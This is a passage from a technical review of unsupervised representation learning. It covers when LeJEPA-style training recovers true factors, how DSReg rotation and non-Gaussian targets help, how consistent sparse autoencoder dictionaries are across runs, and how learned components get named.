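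w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

This is a weighted average of ever smaller numbers, and it reaches ρ only if the whole component is linear. With ρ = 0.9:

| Component of the code | Correlation between views | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| s₁, or any rotated blend such as (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| s₁s₂, or (s₁² − 1)/√2 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| (s₁³ − 3s₁)/√6 | 0.729 | 0.542 |
| A component of the radius-dependent rotation by 45° · r | at most 0.857 | at least 0.285 |

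Neither LeJEPA's Gaussian target nor a flow's likelihood can distinguish the map in the last row from the true factors. The alignment loss is higher for this map than for the true factors, however, because only about 75 per cent of each component's variance is linear in the factors and the rest comes from terms of degree three or higher.

The theorem states that the loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, with equality only if h(s) = Qs for a rotation or reflection Q. Klindt and colleagues checked the argument in the proof checker Lean, taking some standard background results as given. The proof uses only part of the Gaussian constraint, the requirement that components be uncorrelated and have a variance of one. This prevents the encoder from giving all inputs the same code or repeating one factor in several components. The rest of the result comes from alignment, which relies on the supplied pairing.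 The theorem also makes assumptions about the world, namely that the factors are Gaussian and that they change by a linear step that is equally large for all of them.

### Why the factors have to be Gaussian

At least within a certain class of worlds, LeJEPA's linear guarantee holds only for Gaussian factors, which linear ICA cannot separate. In this class, the factors are independent and change separately, both views have the same distribution, and each new value is a function of the old one plus independent noise. Klindt and colleagues prove that if every optimal whitened code for a world in this class is linear in the factors, then the factors are Gaussian.

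The proof treats the change between views as a diffusion in continuous time. Consider one factor with density p, and let K be the constant strength of the noise. The slowest-changing function of this factor always rises or falls steadily, but it is usually curved. It can be the factor itself (centred at zero) only if

K · (log p)′(s) = −λs

for some rate λ. Integrating gives log p(s) = −λs²/(2K) plus a constant, which is a Gaussian. A disc that diffuses between two walls illustrates the problem, although reflection at a wall isn't additive noise. Its position s ends up uniform between 0 and 1, and the slowest function is cos(πs), which compresses the scale near the walls.

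Gaussian factors are necessary but not sufficient for the linear guarantee. For example, a transition could first flip the sign of every value between −1 and 1 and then apply the usual step. The factors would still be Gaussian, but the slowest functions would no longer be linear.

The factors must also change at similar speeds, with the fastest changing less than twice as fast as the slowest. Suppose position has a correlation of 0.95 between views and colour has 0.85. The square of position then has a correlation of 0.95² = 0.90, which is higher than that of colour. If a two-component code only has to be white, the best one contains position and its square but not colour. Klindt and colleagues observed this kind of substitution in an experiment. The speed condition is doubtful for pairs of crops, where the object's identity never changes but its position in the frame changes a lot.

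### How the error grows when training is imperfect

Real training reaches neither perfect alignment nor perfect whitening. Let δ be the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds the lowest value possible for a code with the same total variance. Let ε be the distance between the code's covariance matrix and the identity matrix, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. Klindt and colleagues prove that if the code has mean zero, some rotation or reflection Q satisfies

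E‖h(s) − Qs‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

The nonlinear part of the code has a correlation of at most ρ² between views, compared with ρ for the linear part, so each unit of nonlinear variance adds at least 2(ρ − ρ²) to the loss. An excess loss of δ therefore allows at most D units of nonlinear variance. The linear part has a covariance within ε + D of the identity, so its matrix is within ε + D of some Q. The linear and nonlinear errors are uncorrelated, so their squares add up to the bound.

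For example, let ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.05. Then D = 0.018/0.18 = 0.1, and the squared error, summed over all components, is at most 0.1 + 0.15² = 0.1225. With two factors, whose variances add up to 2, this bound is about 6 per cent of the total variance.

The same excess gives a much weaker guarantee when the two views are nearly identical. At ρ = 0.99, an excess of 0.018 gives D = 0.91, and the bound is almost useless. A more basic problem with real data is that calculating δ requires ρ, the correlation of the unknown factors. A high alignment loss could therefore mean either that the code is nonlinear or that the factors change faster than expected.

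### What the LeJEPA experiments found

Klindt and colleagues first tested LeJEPA on two Gaussian factors mixed by each of four maps. One map was a radius-dependent rotation, so the observations were already standard normal before training. LeJEPA recovered the factors up to a rotation for all four maps.

They then increased the number of factors from 2 to 4,096. A linear readout from the code explained more than 99.9 per cent of the factors' variance for up to 2,048 factors. With 4,096 factors this fell to 66 per cent, but larger training batches raised it back to 99.9 per cent. The encoder's architecture was built to invert this particular mixing map, so the test shows that the optimisation works at scale, but not that an ordinary network could represent the solution. A method that only whitens the codes did just as well up to 2,048 factors, as the theory predicts.

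A simulated robot arm with two joints gave a more realistic test. When the joint angles were Gaussian and the pairs followed the assumed step, linear recovery rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.9 and above (1 is perfect). With frames from an arm performing a task, the joint angles linearly explained at most half of the code's variance. Predicting the angles from the code worked better, with scores of 0.80 and 0.78 for the two angles at the best spacing between frames. The task data violated several assumptions at once, so the experiment does not show which violation mattered most.

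The true factors behind photographs are unknown, so the researchers trained linear classifiers to predict nine annotated properties from the codes. The classifiers reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.677 on LeJEPA's codes and 0.589 on those of DINO, another label-free method trained on the same images. LeJEPA's higher accuracy is consistent with the theory but falls far short of showing that its codes are a rotation of the true factors.

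### Finding the axes from the observations

Even perfect LeJEPA training recovers the factors only up to a rotation, so a single component of the code may still mix position with colour. In the Gaussian world, rotating the codes doesn't change their distribution. It doesn't change the joint distribution of the codes of two views either, because every factor has the same correlation ρ between views. So no criterion that uses only the codes can find the factors' axes, even if it compares the codes in pairs.

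It would help if the factors changed at different speeds. If ρ is 0.9 for position and 0.85 for colour, one 45-degree blend in the first view has a covariance of −0.025 with the other blend in the second view, while the corresponding covariance for the true factors is zero. An older method from slow feature analysis uses differences in speed to extract one factor at a time, starting with the slowest. Klindt and colleagues describe it as fragile, and its errors build up as the number of factors grows.

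Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, get the missing information from the original observations. They define a factor's footprint as the set of observed variables, such as pixel values, that it affects. Consider

x₁ = s₁ + sin s₂, x₂ = s₂ + sin s₂.

The footprint of s₁ is {x₁} and that of s₂ is {x₁, x₂}, so there are three dependencies. If we rotate the factors by 45 degrees, both new components affect both variables, which makes four dependencies. Searching all rotations for the fewest dependencies therefore recovers s₁ and s₂.

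Their theorem's first condition, structural diversity, is that no two factors have the same footprint. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another, as in this example. The structural sparsity condition of Zheng, Ng and Zhang rules out such nesting, so structural diversity is strictly weaker.

Whether the condition holds for the disc can depend on what counts as an observed variable. In greyscale images, position and colour affect the same pixels, so the condition fails. It holds if the images record red, green and blue separately and no colour on the scale from red to blue contains green. The grey background does contain green, so moving the disc changes the green values but recolouring it does not, and the footprints of position and colour differ. Like structural sparsity, the condition is doubtful when the observed data are themselves a network's distributed code.

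The second condition prevents accidental cancellation. For each observed variable x_r, a weighted sum of its derivatives with respect to the factors that affect it,

Σᵢ cᵢ · ∂x_r/∂sᵢ,

may be zero everywhere only if all the constants cᵢ are zero. The variable x = s₁ + s₂ violates this. Both derivatives equal one, so their difference is always zero, and x does not depend on the blend (s₂ − s₁)/√2 at all. A rotation could then remove dependencies by mixing factors. The condition therefore excludes observations that are linear in several factors.

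If no dependencies cancel, a latent that mixes several factors has all the dependencies of each of those factors. We can replace each mixed latent with one of its own factors, using a different factor each time, without adding any dependencies. Because no two factors have the same set of dependencies, at least one latent ends up with fewer. The rotation with the fewest dependencies therefore contains no mixed latents, and it recovers the factors up to order and sign.

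Counting dependencies exactly is impractical, so DSReg approximates the count. It picks a set of codes and, around each one, fits a linear regression that predicts the observed variables from neighbouring codes. It then looks for the rotation that minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This needs no decoder or retraining. However, the sum also depends on how strong the dependencies are, and the theorem covers only their number. In one synthetic test with exact derivatives, DSReg reached an average mean correlation coefficient of 0.90 instead of 1. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to the approximation, because the rotation with the smallest sum sometimes mixes the factors slightly.

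### How well DSReg separates factors

The same synthetic test included principal component analysis and FastICA, which use only the codes. They scored 0.62 and 0.64, about the same as the unrotated codes, which scored 0.65. When Zheng and colleagues gave two factors identical footprints, DSReg recovered the pair's joint information but could not separate them, again as the theory predicts.

They also used the Shapes3D renderer to make images from six Gaussian factors, with pairs that follow the assumed step. The image data therefore satisfy LeJEPA's assumptions by design.

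| Method | Mean correlation coefficient | Mutual information gap | Variance of the factors explained by a linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 0.640 | 0.069 | 0.861 |
| LeJEPA, then DSReg | 0.921 | 0.419 | 0.861 |
| β-VAE | 0.272 | 0.080 | 0.191 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.277 | 0.102 | 0.199 |

DSReg greatly improved the match between components and factors, while the linear readout stayed the same because a rotation loses no information. The comparison with the VAEs is less fair because they trained on single images without the pairing and with an untuned β. On dSprites, where the researchers did tune β, DSReg still beat both VAEs but scored only about 0.60. LeJEPA's code limited the score there, because a linear readout explained only about half of the factors' variance and a rotation cannot add the missing information.

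A trained network's components can thus closely match known factors without concept labels, if the data come in suitable pairs and the original observations are still available. However, all of these tests used simulated or rendered data. How well DSReg works on real video depends on whether the video's factors are roughly Gaussian and change at similar speeds, which the method cannot correct afterwards.

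### Factors that are angles or directions

Some factors, such as an angle (a point on a circle) or a viewing direction (a point on a sphere), cannot be Gaussian. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) extends the LeJEPA theory to such factors. The extension assumes that the second view comes from a random walk that stays on the curved space, and it uses a target distribution for the codes that matches the distribution of the factors. If both the factors and the target are uniform on a sphere, every optimal code is a rotation or reflection of the true direction.

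This doesn't contradict the theorem that only Gaussian factors work. The three coordinates of a point on a sphere are dependent, since their squares add up to a constant, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The recovered components are therefore also dependent.

In general, the guarantee requires the coordinates of the space to change more slowly than any nonlinear function on it, and it is stronger when the gap between them is larger. The slowest nonlinear functions change twice as fast as the coordinates in the Gaussian world and three times as fast on an ordinary sphere. At ρ = 0.9, the correlation of these functions between views is therefore 0.9² = 0.81 in the Gaussian world and 0.9³ = 0.729 on the sphere. With an alignment excess of 0.018 and a perfectly matched distribution, the bound on the squared error is 0.11 for the Gaussian and 0.055 for a sphere whose coordinates have a variance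 of one. The sphere's advantage shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

The target also determines which ambiguity remains. Nicollier and colleagues prove that an optimal code can differ from the factors only by a rotation or reflection that maps the space onto itself. For a Gaussian or a sphere, this includes every rotation and reflection. Two joint angles form a torus, which we can write as two circles by using the cosine and sine of each angle. The only rotations and reflections that preserve this shape turn or reflect each circle separately, or swap the two. A perfect fit would therefore separate the two joints, whereas the Gaussian theory does not guarantee that its factors are separated.

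In the experiments, a network was trained on rendered images with each of three targets. The table shows the share of the factors' variance that a linear readout recovered from the code.

| Factors | Gaussian target, 2 outputs | Sphere target, 3 outputs | Torus target, 4 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in a plane | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Viewing direction | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Two joint angles | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 in 5 of 10 runs |

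The matched target did best every time, but several of the low scores mainly reflect a shortage of outputs. A viewing direction has three coordinates with equal variance, so a linear readout from two outputs can recover at most two thirds of the total variance. For the four coordinates of the joint angles, the limits are 0.5 with two outputs and 0.75 with three. The measured scores of 0.669, 0.493 and 0.737 are almost exactly at these limits.

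A larger experiment avoids this problem. Its factors were points on a product of two 64-dimensional spheres, which takes 130 coordinates to describe. Models with 130 outputs recovered 0.967 of the variance with the matched target, and 0.795 or 0.846 with the Gaussian target, depending on how the researchers enforced it. The shape of the target therefore matters even when there are enough outputs. In both experiments, the researchers used the true factors to choose how strongly to enforce the target, which someone with only unlabelled data could not do.

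That person would also have to guess the shape of the factors before training. The training losses can give some warning of failure. In the five unsuccessful torus runs, linear recovery averaged only 0.597, and the alignment loss was 0.093, compared with 0.052 in the successful runs. The best possible loss was 1 − ρ = 0.05, which the researchers knew because they had generated the pairs themselves.

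## Sparse dictionaries in place of independent components

Invertible flows and standard linear ICA can return at most as many components as the latent code has coordinates, but a language model in superposition has more features than that. Researchers who study language models therefore mostly use sparse autoencoders, which also need no labels but replace independence with the assumption that each input involves only a few of a very large number of features.

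### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a code

Let h be a latent code with N coordinates, such as the numbers a language model holds at one layer for one token (a word or part of a word). A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of K entries d₁, …, d_K. Each entry is a direction in the latent space, stored as a vector of length one, and K is usually several times N. An encoder gives every entry a coefficient, nearly always zero, and the decoder adds up the result:

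ĥ = b + a₁d₁ + … + a_K d_K,

where b is a learned offset. In the basic version, the encoder multiplies h − b by a matrix and sets negative results to zero. Training minimises

E[ ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|a₁| + … + |a_K|) ],

which Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give in a slightly more general form as the common objective in a survey of 138 studies. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, favours few and small coefficients. If entries could have any length, training could evade the penalty by making them longer and the coefficients smaller.

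The popular TopK version drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients for each input. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a dictionary of 4,096 entries and a k of 40 for 768-coordinate codes from the small language model Pythia-160M, so each code uses about 1 per cent of the dictionary.

Linear ICA can find its coefficients by inverting a square matrix, but a sparse autoencoder cannot, because its dictionary has more entries than the code has coordinates. Infinitely many sets of coefficients therefore reproduce the same code, and sparsity is the criterion for selecting among them. The objective does not reward independence, so entries for "baseball" and "pitching" can be active together as often as the two concepts occur together in the text.

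There is no Gaussian target either, and the coefficients are far from Gaussian. A coefficient that is zero for 99 per cent of inputs and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal probability has an excess kurtosis of 97. Rotating the dictionary entries therefore makes the codes less sparse. Suppose d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular and an input has the code 3d₁. If we rotate both entries by 45 degrees, the same input needs both of them, with coefficients of magnitude 2.12 each. Its code then uses two of the k places instead of one, and its L1 penalty rises from 3 to 4.24.

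This preference for one set of axes depends on inputs that contain one feature without the other. None of the disc images are like this, because every disc has a position and a colour. Sparse dictionaries suit features that are absent from most inputs, such as a mention of baseball.

### When a sparse code is unique

Even with a known dictionary, the coefficients may be ambiguous. Add a third entry, d₃ = (d₁ + d₂)/√2, and allow two active entries. Then

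2d₁ + d₂ = d₁ + √2 · d₃,

so two different sparse codes rebuild the same latent code perfectly. In general, if two codes with k active entries give the same result, subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2k entries that adds up to zero. The codes are therefore unique if every set of 2k entries is linearly independent. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, call this the spark condition.

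They also adapt a classical theorem to the case where the dictionary is unknown. If two dictionaries satisfy the spark condition and exactly rebuild the data generated by a suitable set of k · C(K, k)² sparse codes, they must be the same up to order and scale. Here C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from K. The formula gives 940,800 codes for 16 entries and k = 3, and a number with about 195 digits for 4,096 entries and k = 40.

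This many examples are sufficient but not necessary. In a synthetic test with 16 true features in 8 dimensions, Song and colleagues used only 50,000 examples, and a TopK autoencoder recovered the features with a mean cosine of 0.97. But they overstate the theorem when they say it explains why TopK dictionaries can be consistent, because no real dataset comes near the number of examples in the theorem and no real dictionary reconstructs language-model codes exactly.

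Nelson and colleagues prove a less strict result. They treat the latent codes as points on a curved surface, which the autoencoder covers with flat patches. Each patch contains the codes that one set of k dictionary entries can rebuild. Two trained autoencoders must have nearly the same dictionary and coefficients, up to order and sign, if four conditions hold.

- The reconstruction error is low for practically every input.
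- The data sample each patch densely, so that its coefficients fill a region with positive volume. A few points would not pin down the patch.
- Entries that occur together are sufficiently distinct. For any coefficients a on the entries used by two observed codes, the squared length of Da must lie between (1 − δ) and (1 + δ) times that of a, where D is the matrix of entries.
- Entries occur in varied combinations. Any entry must sometimes be the only one that two inputs share, and no two entries may always occur together.

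For example, suppose two entries, d₁ and d₂, have a cosine of 0.9. The coefficients (1, −1) have a squared length of 2, but d₁ − d₂ has a squared length of only 0.2, so δ is at least 0.9. Moving one unit of coefficient from one entry to the other hardly changes the code, so a small reconstruction error could hide the swap. Classical theorems require distinctness for every possible combination of entries, which nobody can check, but Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that the data produce.

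The fourth condition separates entries within a patch. If one input contains "cat" and "garden" and another contains "cat" and "sofa", each pair of entries spans a plane, and the two planes meet in a line, which is the direction for "cat". *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses intersections of this kind in a related proof, and also shows that the dictionary's size doesn't have to be known in advance. If a sparse dictionary describes every code exactly, and its features occur in all combinations with sufficiently varied strengths, no other dictionary can do so with fewer active entries. Any smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many active entries for some inputs.

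Two encoders can share a dictionary and still assign different coefficients to the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every encoder that uses all the entries has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different entries on some inputs. The three entries in the plane show how this can happen.

### Two entries that always occur together

Suppose the true features d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular and always occur together, with neither ever more than twice as strong as the other. Consider the mixtures

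u = (2d₁ + d₂)/√5 and v = (d₁ + 2d₂)/√5.

| Latent code | Coefficients of d₁ and d₂ | Their sum | Coefficients of u and v | Their sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3d₁ + 3d₂ | 3, 3 | 6 | 2.24, 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 4d₁ + 5d₂ | 4, 5 | 9 | 2.24, 4.47 | 6.71 |
| 5d₁ + 4d₂ | 5, 4 | 9 | 4.47, 2.24 | 6.71 |

The true features and the mixtures both reconstruct every code perfectly with at most two active entries, so a TopK autoencoder with k = 2 has the same loss for either dictionary. An L1 penalty favours the mixtures, because their coefficients sum to 25 per cent less for every input. Every L1 run would therefore return the same two mixtures, and perfect agreement between runs would not be evidence that they had found the true features.

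An input that contains d₁ alone, such as 3d₁, changes this. The true dictionary needs one entry to represent it, while the mixtures need two, with coefficients of 4.47 and −2.24. An encoder that outputs only positive numbers cannot produce the negative coefficient.

Ambiguity remains even if only one feature depends on the other. Every cat is an animal, but many animals are not cats. Using an identity that Peng and colleagues discuss, we can replace the entry for "cat" with "cat" minus some amount of "animal", and raise the coefficient of "animal" to compensate whenever a cat appears. Both entries are active on the same inputs as before, so someone who names entries by looking at those inputs would notice no difference. But adding the altered "cat" entry to a code would make it less animal-like.

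### How far separate runs agree

The usual test is to train two autoencoders on the same codes with different random seeds, then pair their entries to maximize the total cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders and measured how often an entry's decoder direction reappeared, also using a cosine threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues, Nelson and colleagues, and Choi, Lim and colleagues (*Beyond SAEs*, 2026) report the average cosine of the matched decoder directions.

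| Source | Network | Dictionary entries | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Shared entries | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Shared entries | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Average rate of reappearance | about 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Mean cosine, TopK | 0.80 |
| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 4,096 | Mean cosine, TopK | 0.81 |
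| Choi and colleagues | Two vision and two language models | 3,072 to 12,288 | Mean cosine, new method | 0.84 |

All of these results are far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. The figures also disagree less than they seem to, because Paulo and Belrose used a stricter test and larger dictionaries, and they found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so their 0.80 is a best case. It is harder to explain why Paulo and Belrose found TopK dictionaries less stable than those trained with the L1 penalty, while Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent.

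Entries also vary widely around the average. In the TopK dictionaries of Song and colleagues, entries that were active at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for entries active more than 26,700 times. Gerasimov and colleagues found that many entries reappear in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappears in almost none. Removing these unstable entries harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable entries.

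Sparse autoencoders can reconstruct almost equally well even when few of their dictionary entries match. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Those trained on 5 million tokens already reconstructed almost as well as the reference. But for one type of autoencoder on the language model Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of entries strictly matched the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million.

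Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs. Naming thousands of dictionary entries takes a lot of work, and the names carry over to a new run only if the entries do. Song and colleagues also consider an entry that recurs across runs less likely to be an accident of one random start. This is a good reason to measure agreement, although a stable entry can still be a mixture.

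Low agreement between runs does not prove that the dictionaries missed the true features either. In another synthetic test from the same paper, dictionaries with 160 entries were trained on data with 80 true features. The entries matched true features with a mean cosine similarity of 0.95, but separate runs matched each other at only 0.77 because each run filled its spare entries differently.

### Trying to make dictionaries agree

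Nelson and colleagues changed the autoencoder to match their theorem more closely. They first allowed negative coefficients, so a dictionary no longer needs separate entries for opposite directions. They then added a penalty on similar entries that occur together, and finally an encoder that refines its coefficients over five steps. To compare coefficients between two runs, they divided the number of entries that both runs activate on an input by the number that at least one run activates.

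| Version (each adds to the one above) | Pythia-160M: error | Dictionary cosine | Active entries in common | DINOv2: active entries in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| Negative coefficients | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| Penalty on similar entries | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| Five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

With k = 40, a fraction of 0.398 means that two TopK runs share roughly 23 of the 40 entries each activates on an input. Allowing negative coefficients raises the number of shared entries to about 31 for Pythia. The penalty, which targets the theorem's third condition, raises agreement on DINOv2, a vision model, but lowers it on Pythia.

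The five-step encoder has the lowest error, but its runs agree the least. On synthetic data with randomly chosen features, it had an error of 0.001 and its runs agreed almost perfectly. Nelson and colleagues attribute the difference to optimisation. Real codes may also violate the theorem's assumptions. An error of 0.148 on codes of length one is also still far from zero.

Choi and colleagues remove the encoder. For each latent code, their method, ConSDL, solves a small optimisation problem to find the non-negative coefficients that minimise reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. Because the penalty makes the active coefficients too small, ConSDL then recalculates them without it. It updates the dictionary while holding the coefficients fixed. A further penalty keeps dictionary entries that are active together from becoming near-copies of each other.

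ConSDL uses this design because a one-step encoder leaves errors in the coefficients, and these errors carry over into each dictionary update. In one synthetic test, an ordinary autoencoder's dictionary had a mean cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true dictionary, but its coefficients had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Optimising the coefficients for each input, without changing the dictionary, raised the correlation to 0.98. ConSDL recovered dictionaries and coefficients almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, including some where the ordinary autoencoders failed.

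Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six existing autoencoders on real networks, using three training runs for each of 36 combinations of network, dictionary size and sparsity. ConSDL's dictionary agreement of 0.84 was 17.6 per cent above the autoencoders' average, but only 1.9 per cent above the best of them. Its main advantage was in the coefficients, whose average correlation between runs was 0.78, 13.3 per cent above the best existing method. The networks were small, and ConSDL takes more computation to train because it solves an optimisation problem for every input.

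A dictionary can also score high on agreement by repeating a few easy directions. In their experiments on the vision model CLIP, dictionary agreement was 0.85 without the penalty on near-copies and 0.78 with it, but without the penalty 5,564 of the 12,288 entries were duplicates.

### Splitting, absorption and curved concepts

Training runs with different dictionary sizes can divide the same concept more or less finely. In feature splitting, several narrower entries in a larger dictionary replace one entry of a small dictionary. In absorption, a narrow entry replaces a broad one on some of the inputs that the broad one should cover. Suppose the word "lion" activates one entry for "starts with L" and another for lions, each with a coefficient of 1. A single merged entry with a coefficient of 1.41 reconstructs the same code, using one active entry instead of two and lowering the L1 penalty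 from 2 to 1.41. The "starts with L" entry then doesn't activate on "lion", although the code still contains the information about the first letter.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured splitting and absorption for first-letter features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders. Splitting was more common in sparser dictionaries, and absorption was more common in wider and sparser ones. The lion example violates the fourth condition of Nelson and colleagues because the narrow feature never occurs without the broad one.

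Peng and colleagues give evidence that not all entries split as a dictionary grows, and that splitting can reverse. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on the outputs of two large text-embedding models. About 70 per cent of the entries in a 4,096-entry dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. An entry for words starting with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. This decline disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active entries as the largest, which suggests that the splitting was caused by an overly strict limit on active entries.

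ConSDL's runs agree more than those of the other methods, but it also divided one concept more finely as its dictionary grew. On CLIP, its entry for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponds to six entries in a larger one, for features such as fur, tails and puppies. Two ordinary autoencoders keep a nearly identical retriever entry at both sizes. Agreement between seeds at one dictionary size therefore does not show that this size gives the right level of detail.

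Some continuous concepts correspond to curves or surfaces rather than separate directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) shows this in language models, where the days of the week, for example, form a cycle. A dictionary can represent such a shape with many entries that each cover a small part of it, and different training runs can divide it differently.

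Suppose the data points are spread evenly around a circle in a plane. Three dictionary entries spaced 120 degrees apart can rebuild any point on the circle with at most two positive coefficients, and any rotation of those entries does exactly as well. If two runs learn sets that differ by a 60-degree rotation, each entry's closest counterpart has a cosine of only 0.5. No entries would count as shared at the usual threshold, even though both runs found the same plane.

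Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable entries from different runs lie largely in the same subspace, so the runs seem to yield different axes within it. However, the subspace's effective dimension is about 60 per cent of the whole space's, so it is much less specific than a plane.

### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the latent space, not a complete list of the features a model uses. Whether that is enough depends on how the dictionary is used. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) distinguish acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. For known concepts, simpler methods often work better. They cite a comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks in which classifiers trained on sparse coefficients did not outperform classifiers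 trained on the original codes. For discovery, they give examples such as finding which concepts in a headline predict how many people click on it, where nobody can name the concepts in advance.

Discovery of this kind doesn't need a unique dictionary. If an entry suggests that headlines about protests attract clicks, a researcher can test the idea on new headlines, and the result holds whether or not the next run contains the same entry. But a single run doesn't find everything. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs, about 35 per cent of entries still appeared in only one of them, and some of these were easy to interpret. Training several dictionaries reduces the problem. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries of several runs and built new dictionaries from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries reached nearly the usual reconstruction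 quality.

Claims about the network itself need more evidence than a single training run. A feature's absence from one dictionary is poor evidence that the network lacks it, since training with another seed might have produced an entry for it. Squires and Ravikumar point out that edits are also affected, because if two runs extract different concepts, the same change to a concept produces different changes to the latent code.

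Nelson and colleagues argue that if two dictionaries suggest different mechanisms, they cannot both be right. This holds if we read each dictionary as a list of the network's basic units. But in the circle example, both sets of three entries describe the codes correctly, and it would be a mistake to treat any single entry as a unit. A researcher can instead attribute to the network the plane and the circle within it, which both runs recover.

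## Naming components after training and testing the names

Flows, autoencoders and sparse dictionaries all return numbered components without names. A person or another program has to name them afterwards by comparing what each component does with concepts people already have.

### Ways of finding a name

The most common way to name a component is to look at the inputs that activate it most. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes this as a search over held-out images x for the largest values of ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where φ(x) is the latent code and eᵢ picks out coordinate i. A viewer then looks for a feature that the top-scoring images share. If the model has a decoder, the viewer can also change one component, hold the others fixed and see how the decoded image changes. Another method starts from a concept and averages the difference between the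 codes of images with and without it, as Esser and colleagues did for beards and smiles.

Sparse dictionaries have too many entries for this, so a language model usually writes the names. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe a basic version, in which the model compares texts where an entry has a high value with texts where it has a low value, and describes what the first group has in common. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, also score the names. GPT-4o-mini first writes a description from up to 15 strongly activating passages. A second copy of the model is given the description and 100 test passages, half of which activate the entry, and predicts which ones do. The name's score is the share of correct predictions.

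*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) names the units of image classifiers using Broden, a collection of images with labels for individual pixels. The method finds the 0.5 per cent of image locations where a unit is most active and compares this region with the regions that show each of 1,197 concepts. The score is the area of overlap divided by the combined area. The unit gets the name of the best-scoring concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8 per cent of their area. Among units that people could interpret, raters found 71 per cent of the automatic names descriptive in the top convolutional layer, compared with 91 per cent of names written by people. In the lowest layer, they found 37 per cent of the automatic names and 82 per cent of the human ones descriptive.

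All of these methods reintroduce human concepts, and some reintroduce labels. Averaging needs examples sorted into two sets by attribute, but only after training. Network Dissection needs pixel labels for every concept it can assign, and Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores badly if its concept is missing from Broden. Automatic naming needs no new annotations, but the language model learned its vocabulary from human text and may have no word for an unfamiliar structure.

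### Beards, men and independence

Suppose that 40 per cent of the people in a photo collection are men, a quarter of the men have beards, and none of the women do. Bearded men make up 10 per cent of the collection. If "beard" and "male" were independent, bearded men would make up only 0.10 × 0.40, or 4 per cent. So two independent components cannot be "beard" and "male", however well the model is trained.

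The mutual information between "beard" and "male" is 0.10 nats. If one component reveals whether a person has a beard and another reveals their sex, the total correlation of the two components is at least 0.10 nats. The Gaussian likelihood loss penalises this dependence, so it favours a model that mixes the attributes. In a standard normal latent space, the correlation between positions along two directions equals the cosine of the angle between them. The correlation between "beard" and "male" is 0.41. Two continuous scores with this correlation would need directions about 66 degrees apart, so they could not both be coordinate axes.

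The Darmois construction gives one example of what independent components could be instead. The first component is the person's sex, and the second is their percentile for facial hair among people of the same sex. At the 90th percentile, a man has a beard and a woman does not, so changing only the first component from female to male adds a beard to the decoded face. Both components are easy to describe, but neither represents whether the person has a beard.

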